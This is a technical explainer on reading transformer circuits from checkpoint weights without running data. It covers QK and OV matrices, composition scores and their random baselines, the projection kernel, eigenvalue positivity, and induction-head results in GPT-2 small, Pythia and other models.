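# Weight-based measures of transformer circuit formation without running data

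## What can be read from a checkpoint without running the model?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. What it has learned is stored in a fixed set of matrices, called its weights. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them over many thousands of steps. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Some developers publish the whole series. The Pythia models, for example, have public checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000.

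Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use these series of checkpoints to find out when a circuit forms. A circuit is a small group of components that carry out one recognisable operation. Researchers usually look for one by running each checkpoint on some text and recording what its components do. Weight-based measures don't require running the model. They multiply together a few matrices from the checkpoint file and summarise the product in a number. The meaning of that number depends on which matrices are multiplied, so we first describe the parts of the transformer.

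### The matrices of an attention head

This description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector of d_model numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. An unembedding table then converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

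An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream. Each head has its own four matrices.

| Matrix | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | d_head × d_model | makes the query: what this position looks for |
| W_K | d_head × d_model | makes the key: what this position offers to a search |
| W_V | d_head × d_model | makes the value: what a position passes on if attended to |
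| W_O | d_model × d_head | writes the result back into the residual stream |
| W_E (whole model) | d_model × n_vocab | embedding table |
| W_U (whole model) | n_vocab × d_model | unembedding table |

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head scores how much position i should attend to position j by taking the dot product of a query and a key:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

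A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and writes out the result:

output(i) = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head's four weight matrices act only in two pairs. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, scores how much one position attends to another. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Both products can be computed from a checkpoint alone, but the attention weights A_ij cannot, because they also depend on the input tokens.

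The products are worth studying rather than the four factors because an individual entry of a factor such as W_Q means nothing by itself. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible d_head × d_head matrix G, and W_K by the inverse transpose of G, leaves W_Q^T W_K unchanged. The model behaves exactly as before, although every entry of W_Q and W_K may have changed. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, checked this numerically and found that the QK matrix and its eigenvalues stayed the same to about fourteen decimal places.

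W_QK and W_OV are both large matrices with low rank. In the models that Elhage and colleagues used, a layer typically had twelve heads with d_head = 64, which makes d_model 768 and W_QK a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries. But W_K first maps each vector of 768 numbers to 64 numbers, and W_Q^T cannot recover what is lost, so the outputs span at most 64 dimensions. The rank of W_QK is therefore at most d_head. The same holds for W_OV, where W_V reduces the dimensions. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream thus have no effect on a given head's keys. One head can easily write into directions that a later head ignores, and then the two have no direct connection. Whether two heads connect depends on the weights, so weight-based measures can detect it.

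The equations leave out two details of real models. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of that operation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a scaling factor that varies with the input. Many recent models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Li notes that in those models x_i^T W_QK x_j gives the true score only when i = j. For other pairs, the rotation must be included.

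### Singular values, eigenvalues and the Frobenius norm

Take the matrix M with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0). It sends the vector (x, y) to (4y, x).

The singular values of M measure how much it stretches vectors. M turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, here 4 and 1. The rank of M is the number of singular values above zero.

The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for M is √(16 + 1) ≈ 4.12. Using the singular values in place of the entries gives the same result.

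An eigenvalue of M is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, so M only rescales v. M sends (2, 1) to (4, 2), so 2 is an eigenvalue, and it sends (2, −1) to (−4, 2), so −2 is the other. The eigenvalues always add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero here.

Changing the second row to (−1, 0) leaves the singular values at 4 and 1 and the norm at 4.12, but the eigenvalues become 2i and −2i, so the matrix no longer maps any nonzero real vector to a multiple of itself. Norms and singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts and in how many directions. They don't measure whether it maps a vector to a multiple of itself, which is what matters for copying or matching a token.

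### A previous-token head feeding an induction head

The standard example of a circuit between heads lets a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, the model should predict B. Elhage and colleagues found two heads in different layers doing this together in small attention-only models.

The earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. At the position of B, it attends to A and adds W_OV(prev) x_A to the residual stream, so that position now contains information about A.

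The later one is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. At the second A it forms a query from x_A and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. If the previous-token head put nearly all its attention on A, and if one ignores everything else in the stream, the score for the position of B is

x_A^T W_QK(ind) [x_B + W_OV(prev) x_A] = x_A^T W_QK(ind) x_B + x_A^T W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) x_A

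The term with x_B depends on which two tokens it contains. The other term has the same token on both sides, whatever that token is, which lets the head detect a repeat. The circuit works only if the product W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) is large. If the previous-token head writes only into directions that the induction head's keys don't use, the product is zero and the induction head receives nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's key.

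A large product could still match A with an unrelated token, so the product must also give a high score when the tokens on its two sides are the same and a lower one when they differ, roughly as a positive multiple of the identity matrix would. The induction head's own OV matrix must also copy, so that attending to B raises the logit of B. Composition scores measure the size of the product, and eigenvalues test the matching and the copying.

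A single layer cannot do the job this way because a head computes its score from the two positions it compares. Without an earlier head's help, the score for B cannot depend on the token before B. This layering appeared in the small trained models of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), where heads in layer 0 became previous-token heads and heads in layer 1 became induction heads at the same time, around step 200, just as the loss dropped. Ablation, which means removing or altering a component and measuring the change in the model's output or loss, provides evidence for larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on synthetic induction sequences from 4.05% to zero, whereas accuracy was 4.40% after removing a matched set of random heads. Removing nine previous-token heads from OLMo 1B reduced its accuracy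 from 1.00% to zero. Because the baselines are so low, these results are better evidence of the direction of the dependence than of its strength.

This is the minimal version of the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues point out that some induction heads match further back than one token, and that induction heads can form in a second way in models with position embeddings in the residual stream. A small product between two heads therefore rules out only one of the ways a model could perform induction.

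### Behavioural scores

The alternative to reading the weights is to run the model and measure what it does. For example, a head's previous-token score is its average attention from each token to the one immediately before it, over some sample of text.

For induction heads the usual test is the prefix-matching score, also called the induction score. The tester draws N random tokens, writes the sequence out twice, and measures how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed its first occurrence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the formula

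I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The token at position i first occurred at i − N, so i − N + 1 is the place right after it. A head that always attends there scores 1. The random tokens are there for a reason: ordinary text would let a head score well by guessing which words tend to follow which, and random sequences have no such regularities.

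Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by this behaviour together with copying, where the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They preferred a behavioural definition because analysing weights and eigenvalues becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. In their small attention-only models, the two approaches agreed well. High-scoring heads also affect the model's output. When Bajaj and colleagues removed them from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the token that had followed the repeated one fell from 0.0042 with one head removed to 0.0002 with a hundred removed. Across the models they tested, removing random heads mostly raised this probability.

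Behavioural scores have a weakness too, because they depend on the test. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens repeated twice. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used 50 tokens repeated four times and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher, with some as high as 0.98. Yet Bajaj and colleagues report a mean score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B. If that mean covers all heads, the two results are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the newer model and the longer sequence. A cutoff such as 0.3 from one paper shouldn't be used in another without a check.

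### How much data does a "weight-only" measure use?

Papers use phrases like "from the weights" for procedures that differ quite a lot in what they need. It helps to separate three grades.

The strictest measures use only the matrices of the attention heads. For *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small character-level transformers (four layers of six heads each) on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, then removed the embedding and unembedding tables. He gave the remaining 7.1 million parameters to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which could do any computation on the arrays except run the network or any of its layers. Claude formed the QK and OV products, computed their spectra, and compared the heads' composition scores with those of random matrices.

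In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that scored highest for induction when Kundu ran the full models. It often named extra heads too, with measured scores between 0.03 and 0.19. Claude did worse on previous-token heads. It never found the strongest one in the Python model, which is in layer 2, because it had concluded that such heads must be in layer 0. Since this miss came from an assumption about location, it is weak evidence about whether the head could be identified from the weights. Asked what language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times. The experiment covered three tiny models, each with a single induction head above the threshold, and Claude presumably knew the method from its training data. Still, it shows that the wiring between heads can be read from a checkpoint even when the file contains no information about which character is which.

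The embedding and unembedding matrices, W_E and W_U, make it possible to describe a head's action in terms of tokens. The matrix W_E^T W_QK W_E scores every token against every other, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these products has some 2.5 billion entries. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) builds a general method on such projections and uses them to work out what a head does without any training or inference. The method needs no text because W_E and W_U are both part of the checkpoint. However, the projections treat the head as if it read raw token embeddings, which is true in the first attention layer but becomes less true with depth, as earlier layers add their output to the residual stream.

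Researchers often compute a measure from weights alone but choose which matrices to use by observing the model's behaviour. Li, for example, measured how strongly each induction head's QK matrix overlaps with what every earlier head writes. In GPT-2 small, the known previous-token head ranked first for all three induction heads tested, out of 60, 60 and 72 candidates. In Pythia-410m, it ranked first out of 128, 160 and 176. But Li had to know beforehand which heads were induction heads and which earlier head should rank first.

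Olsson and colleagues measured each earlier head's average attention to the previous token on an example text. They used these averages as coefficients in a sum of the matrices W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E, one for each earlier head, and took the trace of the sum. The result therefore depends on the example text as well as the model's weights.

A weight-based measure that relies on labels from a test of the running model still needs forward passes, if only at one checkpoint, and its results depend on arbitrary choices in that test. When Kundu measured the true heads for his comparison using characters drawn uniformly at random, no head in the Japanese or English model passed his threshold of 0.3, so he had to draw characters at their natural frequencies instead. He used these labels only to check the results he read from the weights, so the reading itself needed no data. It would have depended on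 data if he had used the labels to decide what to compute.

In a study of training, the label may also come from a later checkpoint than the one being measured. Li identified the previous-token head at Pythia's final checkpoint, then traced its link to the induction heads backwards across 22 checkpoints. The resulting curve shows when that link grew, but not whether someone looking only at an early checkpoint would have picked out that pair of heads. Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 70,656 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

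## How do composition scores measure whether one head reads what another writes?

The product W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) carries the previous-token head's output into the induction head's keys. Elhage and colleagues divide the norm of this product by the norms of the two matrices to get the composition score, which indicates how strongly the two heads connect. They divide because the product's norm grows whenever either matrix grows, even if the directions that one head writes and the other reads match no better.

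### The Q-, K- and V-composition formulas

Write 1 for a head in an earlier layer and 2 for a head in a later layer. Each score has the form

score = ‖M W_OV(1)‖_F / (‖M‖_F ‖W_OV(1)‖_F)

where M depends on which input of the later head one wants to test.

| Score | Input of the later head | M | What the earlier head can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | query | W_QK(2)^T | what the later head looks for |
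| K-composition | key | W_QK(2) | which positions match the search |
| V-composition | value | W_OV(2) | what the later head passes on |

The transpose in the first row comes from the attention score, x_i^T W_QK(2) x_j, which has the query on the left of the matrix and the key on the right. Suppose x_i contains W_OV(1) y, where y is the vector that the earlier head attended to. The attention score then contains y^T W_OV(1)^T W_QK(2) x_j. The matrix between y and x_j is the transpose of W_QK(2)^T W_OV(1), so the two matrices have the same norm.

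Q- and K-composition alter the later head's attention pattern. V-composition doesn't change that pattern. Instead, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like one additional head with attention pattern A(2) A(1) and OV matrix W_OV(2) W_OV(1). Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in sequence would bring in information from two positions back.

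### The squared score as a weighted average

A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pieces that each read along one direction, multiply by a singular value, and write along another direction. For K-composition, decompose the two matrices as

W_OV(1) = Σ_j s_j u_j w_j^T and W_QK(2) = Σ_i t_i p_i v_i^T

The unit vectors u_j are the directions into which the earlier head writes, with strengths s_j. The unit vectors v_i are the directions from which the later head's keys read, with strengths t_i. Multiplying the matrices gives

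W_QK(2) W_OV(1) = Σ_i Σ_j t_i s_j (v_i · u_j) p_i w_j^T

The p_i are perpendicular to each other, and so are the w_j. The squared Frobenius norm of the sum is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by the squared norms of the two matrices, which are Σ t_i² and Σ s_j², gives

score² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · u_j)², with a_i = t_i² / Σ_k t_k² and b_j = s_j² / Σ_k s_k²

The weights a_i add up to one, as do the b_j, so the squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and the directions the other reads. With d_head = 64, this average has 4,096 terms. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use this expansion in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* to criticise the score, because the weights depend on the squares of the singular values and a few strong directions can dominate.

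To see how large the effect can be, suppose each head has only two singular values, 10 and 1. Their squares are 100 and 1, so the strong direction has weight 100/101 and the weak one 1/101. Suppose also that exactly one writing direction coincides with one reading direction, and that all other pairs are at right angles.

| Directions that coincide | Composition score | Dimensions shared |
|---|---|---|
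| strong with strong | 100/101 ≈ 0.990 | 1 |
| strong with weak | 10/101 ≈ 0.099 | 1 |
| weak with weak | 1/101 ≈ 0.010 | 1 |

The two heads share one dimension in every row, yet the highest score is a hundred times the lowest.

The singular values also limit how high the score can go. If both heads have 64 equal singular values and use the same 64 dimensions, every term has weight 1/4,096 and the squared cosines add up to 64. The squared score is then 1/64, so the score is 0.125. The score therefore isn't a percentage of overlap, and a pair with complete overlap can score far below a pair that shares a single strong direction.

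Strong directions dominate the score in practice. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined the five highest-scoring pairs of heads for each type of composition in GPT-2 small. For most of these pairs, the 10 to 100 largest terms made up nearly all of the squared score. The exceptions involved heads in the middle layers, whose singular values are more even. Some researchers therefore score individual singular components instead of whole heads.

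Whether the weighting is a fault depends on how activations vary in the residual stream. The Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the root-mean-square length of its output when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In that case the weighting is right, because a direction that a head reads ten times more strongly contributes ten times more to its keys. But Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction with a small singular value may carry a large activation, and the attention matrices alone can't show whether it does.

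### The random baseline

Two unrelated heads don't score zero. Take a unit vector pointing in a random direction in d_model dimensions. Its squared components along d_model perpendicular axes add up to one, and no axis is special, so the expected squared component along any one of them is 1/d_model. Each squared cosine in the expansion therefore has expectation 1/d_model when the directions are random. Averaging with weights that add up to one leaves this unchanged:

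expected score² = 1/d_model, so the score is about 1/√d_model

For GPT-2 small, with d_model = 768, this gives 0.036. The baseline depends on neither d_head nor the singular values.

Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, so a score of zero means no more composition than chance. They don't say how they drew the random matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the procedure using 64 random pairs with normally distributed entries, subtracted the mean score, and set negative results to zero. Removing the negative scores discards some information, because a score below the baseline means that the later head tends to read from directions the earlier head writes little to. Elhage and colleagues remarked that most heads compose much less than random matrices do, but they wrote this before discovering a bug in their calculation.

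Subtracting a mean also doesn't correct for the spread around it, which does depend on the singular values. If two heads each have a single nonzero singular value, the squared score is one squared cosine, and its standard deviation is about 1.4 times its mean. Roughly 4.6% of such random pairs would score more than twice the baseline. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so about 430 would appear connected by chance. With 64 equal singular values, the standard deviation of the squared score is only about 2% of the mean, and almost no random pair would reach twice the baseline. Real heads fall between these extremes. A fairer baseline would keep each head's singular values and randomise only the directions, as Li does when testing a different property of QK matrices.

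### The two-layer result and its correction

Elhage and colleagues used the scores to analyse a two-layer attention-only model. They reported that only K-composition stood out, and that all of it came from a single head in layer 0. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. The layer 1 heads that read its output were induction heads. After using the scores to find these heads, the researchers confirmed their behaviour by running the model on repeated sequences of random tokens.

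They also checked whether V-composition mattered, since many small contributions could add up even if no single pair of heads stood out. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and the head outputs withheld from the residual stream. In each further run, they added the head outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed chains one head longer. They compared the losses to measure how much chains of each length contributed, and found that chains of two heads contributed little. Because the attention patterns were fixed in these runs, the result doesn't measure Q- or K-composition.

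After publication they found that the composition figure was wrong. Their software used a shortcut for large low-rank matrices, based on the fact that AB and BA have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues. The shortcut is invalid for the Frobenius norm, which can differ between AB and BA. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is zero but BA isn't.

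The intended quantity for K-composition was ‖W_Q(2)^T W_K(2) W_O(1) W_V(1)‖_F. The software had moved a factor from one end of the product to the other and computed one of these instead:

‖W_K(2) W_O(1) W_V(1) W_Q(2)^T‖_F or ‖W_V(1) W_Q(2)^T W_K(2) W_O(1)‖_F

These products close the chain into a loop. According to Elhage and colleagues, they measure how much the induction head's query uses the same subspace that the previous-token head moved its information into. An induction head needs this because it compares the current token with a copy of an earlier one. The mistaken measure therefore responded strongly to the induction circuit and filtered out most other composition, making the model look simpler than it was.

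In the corrected figure, K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads is as important as before, but the model contains more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from another layer-0 head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that only one layer-0 head takes part in composition no longer holds.

### The projection kernel

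Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a measure that drops the singular values. For the key input, it compares the d_head-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that W_O(1) writes to with the d_head-dimensional subspace that W_K(2) reads from.

The comparison uses principal angles. Choose one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between them is as small as possible, and call this angle θ_1. Then choose a second pair in the same way, with each new vector perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace, and continue until there are d_head angles. The projection kernel is

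PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

PK runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to d_head, when they are identical. If coordinate axes span both subspaces, PK is the number of axes the subspaces share. In the two-singular-value example above, PK equals 1 in all three rows.

Nobody has to search for the angles. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines are the singular values of U^T U′, and so

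PK = ‖U^T U′‖_F² = Σ_i Σ_j (v_i · u_j)²

PK is the expansion of the squared composition score with the singular-value weights removed. When all singular values of both heads are equal, the composition score is √PK / d_head. Yamagiwa and colleagues write the same relation as PK = (d_head × score)², with the score computed on the projection matrices UU^T and U′U′^T.

By the previous argument, each of the d_head² terms has expectation 1/d_model when the subspaces are randomly oriented, so their sum has expectation d_head²/d_model. For GPT-2 small, that is 4,096/768 ≈ 5.33 dimensions out of 64. The approximate distribution that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 in this case, so randomly oriented subspaces are unlikely to produce even a modest excess over 5.33.

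The kernel has the opposite weakness to the composition score, because it counts a head's weakest and strongest directions equally. It also assumes that each weight matrix has full rank d_head, an assumption that Yamagiwa and colleagues found reasonable for GPT-2 small.

They first tried both measures on a public two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. PK for the key input was large for exactly two pairs of heads, which linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of those pairs, and relatively high for many other pairs.

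### Which pairs come out on top in GPT-2 small?

The two measures rank the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in largely the same order overall, but not among the pairs that someone looking for circuits would examine first.

| Input of the later head | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, pairs in the top 3% of either measure |
|---|---|---|
| query | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| key | 0.844 | −0.110 |
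| value | 0.866 | 0.186 |

Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair enters the top group by ranking high on at least one measure, so any pair in the group that is low on one must be high on the other, which lowers the correlation. Still, many pairs in the top 3% by composition score have small PK values, so the two lists do differ.

To judge which list is better, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared both with a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) had found by running GPT-2 small. The circuit completes prompts that introduce two people, such as Alice and Bob, and stop just before naming the person Bob gives something to. The right continuation is "Alice", the name that appears only once. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name. S-Inhibition heads then change the queries of the Name Mover heads so that these heads, which copy a name to the output,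 avoid the repeated one. The circuit also includes previous-token heads, which feed the induction heads, and Backup Name Movers, which take over when the Name Movers are missing.

Several of these links appear among the 20 highest PK values for each input. For queries, the S-Inhibition head L8H10 (head 10 in layer 8, counting from zero) connects to the Name Mover L9H6 and to the Backup Name Movers L10H1 and L10H6. For keys, the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 connect to induction heads. The value edges are much less informative, because only one of the 20, from L10H0 to L11H3, joins two heads that both belong to a known class.

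The 20 highest composition scores for each input involve 46 heads, of which 16 belong to a known class. Many of the others are in early layers, and some edges join heads far apart, such as from layer 1 to layer 11. Some edges link previous-token heads to induction heads, but fewer than with PK. Dividing by the norms doesn't seem to remove all differences of scale. In GPT-2 small, the norms of QK matrices fall with depth and those of OV matrices rise, and V-composition scores tend to be lower where the denominator is larger (rank correlation −0.386).

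A high PK value doesn't prove a dedicated link between two heads. L4H7 has high values with many later heads' keys and also reads from directions that many earlier heads write to. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model and found that L4H7 attends mostly to its own position, which makes it an identity head. It may only relay what is already in the residual stream, and they leave open how much it adds.

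One comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues does support the idea that the projection kernel (PK) detects communication between heads. They computed PK for all 16 pairings of query, key, value and output weights and compared each distribution with the distribution for random subspaces. Pairings of an earlier head's output weights with a later head's query, key or value weights differed strongly from random. The closest to random was the pairing of an earlier head's value weights with a later head's output weights, which have no direct path between them. Even for this pairing, the spread of the observed values differed from the theoretical spread, so they advise caution in using the random distribution for significance tests.

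### Tests on other models

The numerical comparison ranks all pairs by each measure and tests whether heads from the known classes come first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 if all the labelled heads rank above all the others. The table gives the average over query, key and value inputs. BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct are two other small language models, whose labels came from an earlier study of the same task.

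| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general methods for comparing matrices. Scores can be compared within a column but not across columns, because a random order scores roughly the share of heads that have a label. In GPT-2 small, 36 of 144 heads have a label, so a random order would score about 0.25, and the composition score does hardly better than that.

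PK has the best average in all three models, but not the best score for every input type. For value inputs in GPT-2 small, it scores 0.289, compared with 0.428 for Procrustes similarity. For key inputs in Qwen2, the simplified score is slightly higher than PK, at 0.379 compared with 0.369.

The simplified score helps explain PK's advantage over the composition score. It applies the composition formula to only the two matrices that meet in the residual stream, such as W_K(2) and W_O(1), and leaves out W_Q(2) and W_V(1). It still weights directions by singular values. The simplified score closes at least half of the gap between the composition score and PK in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2, and about 30% in GPT-2 small. So a good part of the improvement comes from leaving out the two outer matrices rather than from ignoring singular values. One drawback is that, unlike PK and the full composition score,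 the simplified score changes when W_O and W_V change but their product stays the same.

The test is fairly indirect, because a measure does well by ranking labelled heads highly, whether or not the particular pair is connected in the circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues also assigned some of the labels themselves, adding previous-token and induction heads based on attention patterns. Their tenth previous-token head has a score of only 0.330, compared with 0.988 for L4H11. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters. In Qwen2, as in many recent large models, groups of heads share key and value weights, so PK cannot distinguish the key inputs of heads in the same group. The composition score can, because W_QK includes each head's own query matrix.

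Running text through the model checks the individual links more directly. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced GPT-2 small's predictions back through its heads on 100 prompts from the name task, recording whether each contribution entered through a query, key or value. They ranked the contributing heads from layer 1 upwards.

| Link in the known circuit | Input | Median rank | Share of traces in which it appeared |
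|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | query | 1 | 100% |
| previous-token to induction | key | 3 | 98% |
| duplicate-token to S-Inhibition | value | 1 | 95% |
| induction to S-Inhibition | value | 2 | 96% |

The query and key links agree with the top PK edges, but the two value links are not among the top 20 PK edges for value inputs, many of which lead into L4H7 or L11H3. A link can therefore be prominent when the model performs a task without ranking high by weights.

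### Ranking the sources of a single head

Li's results are much more favorable to the composition score. He ranked the earlier heads by overlap, which is the K-composition score, and the known previous-token head came first for every induction head he tested. In GPT-2 small, L4H11 ranked first for L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9. In Pythia-410m, L5H2 ranked first for L8H6, L10H9 and L11H14.

The same head ranks first all three times in GPT-2 small, so the three results aren't independent. If they were, and the ranks among the 60, 60 and 72 candidates were random, three first places would have a probability of one in 259,200. A head whose output happens to suit most later heads would also rank first three times. This could be true of L4H11, because Yamagiwa and colleagues found that its PK values are high with the keys of many later heads. Its rank for later heads that don't perform induction would be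 a useful control.

These rankings are compatible with the composition score's poor performance in the overall list, because ranking the sources of one head is an easier test than ranking all pairs. When the later head is fixed, W_QK(2) has the same norm, singular values and read directions in every comparison, and only the earlier head varies. A list of all pairs also compares different later heads, whose scores can differ for reasons unrelated to any particular link.

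Suppose one induction head scores 0.08 with its previous-token head and about 0.04 with every other source. Another later head reads mainly from one direction, which many heads write to slightly, and it scores 0.15 with 20 of them. The previous-token head is clearly the induction head's top source, but their pair ranks below all 20 of the others in the overall list. GPT-2 small has 132 heads in layers 1 to 11, each with a highest-scoring source, so a list of 20 pairs must leave out at least 112 of these top pairs.

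The easier test is enough for following a known pair through training to see when the previous-token head starts to stand out among the induction head's possible sources. It is less helpful for finding circuits without labels, because ranking the sources of every head in GPT-2 small would produce a top source for 132 heads, including those with no meaningful source.

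## What do the eigenvalues of a head's QK and OV matrices show?

Reversing the sign of every entry in a head's OV matrix does not change any of its composition scores, but a head that raised the logits of the tokens it attended to would now lower them. Norms and singular values do not depend on sign, so a test for copying or matching needs another measure, usually the eigenvalues.

### Copying and the OV matrix

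The matrix W_U W_OV W_E has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Its column for a token lists what attending to that token adds to each logit. Now suppose a vector t satisfies

W_U W_OV W_E t = λt, with λ positive

The vector t represents a set of tokens, with each entry giving one token's weight. Attending to that set raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. The set might be, for instance, the different capitalisations of one word. Elhage and colleagues point out that most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. Such an eigenvector describes two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. Attending to a token from one set tends to raise the logits of that set and lower those of the other.

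Eigenvalue positivity reduces all the eigenvalues to one number. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes it as

positivity = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs a + bi and a − bi, so the imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 only if every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number. The paper calls this the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is confusing because the value can be negative. One head in its two-head model has a QK matrix with a positivity of −0.65, mostly because of one eigenvalue near −17.5.

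With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the eigenvalues directly would be very slow. But the matrix is a product PR, where P = W_U W_O has d_head columns and R = W_V W_E has d_head rows. If PRt = λt and λ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by R gives

RP (Rt) = λ (Rt)

Rt can't be zero, because then λt would be zero too. So λ is also an eigenvalue of RP = W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only a d_head × d_head matrix. With d_head = 64, a 64 × 64 matrix gives all the nonzero eigenvalues, and the remaining 49,936 or more are zero and don't affect the positivity. This identity is correct for eigenvalues, but Elhage and colleagues' software wrongly applied it to the Frobenius norm.

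A random matrix should have a positivity near zero. Elhage and colleagues compare the OV circuit with Ginibre matrices, which are square matrices with independent, normally distributed entries. The eigenvalues of a Ginibre matrix are spread symmetrically around zero, and most are complex. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, is a product of several matrices and not a Ginibre matrix, but they found that its eigenvalues at random initialisation looked much the same.

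In their one-layer attention-only model, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive eigenvalues. This agreed with their inspection of the largest matrix entries, which showed that most heads raised the logit of the token they attended to. They are less sure what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens, and this helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

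Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV itself, without the embedding tables. Such a head reads a vector from the residual stream and writes back its negative, which they suggest may delete information and free the space for later layers.

### The test on induction heads

An induction head needs positive eigenvalues in two places: its OV circuit and the product that links it to the previous-token head. In terms of tokens, that product is

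W_E^T W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) W_E

Elhage and colleagues computed the positivity of both matrices for the heads in their two-layer model and plotted each head as a point. All the induction heads were in the corner where both values are extremely positive.

A large K-composition score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the result doesn't simply follow from how the researchers found these heads. They first noticed the heads for their large K-composition scores, and the second matrix contains the K-composition product. But replacing W_OV(prev) with its negative leaves the score unchanged and flips the sign of every eigenvalue of the product. The heads could therefore have had the same scores and landed at the opposite end of the plot. The selection also didn't use the induction heads' OV matrices.

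The software bug described earlier doesn't change this, because the mistaken norm ignores the sign of the eigenvalues just as the intended score does.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Positive eigenvalues are weaker evidence than they seem. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

M = [[4, 3], [−2, −1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Its trace is 3 and its determinant is −4 + 6 = 2, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and its positivity is 1, the maximum. Attending to the first token adds 4 to its own logit and subtracts 2 from the other's. Attending to the second token adds 3 to the first token's logit and subtracts 1 from its own. A head with perfect positivity therefore makes the second token less likely whenever it attends to it.

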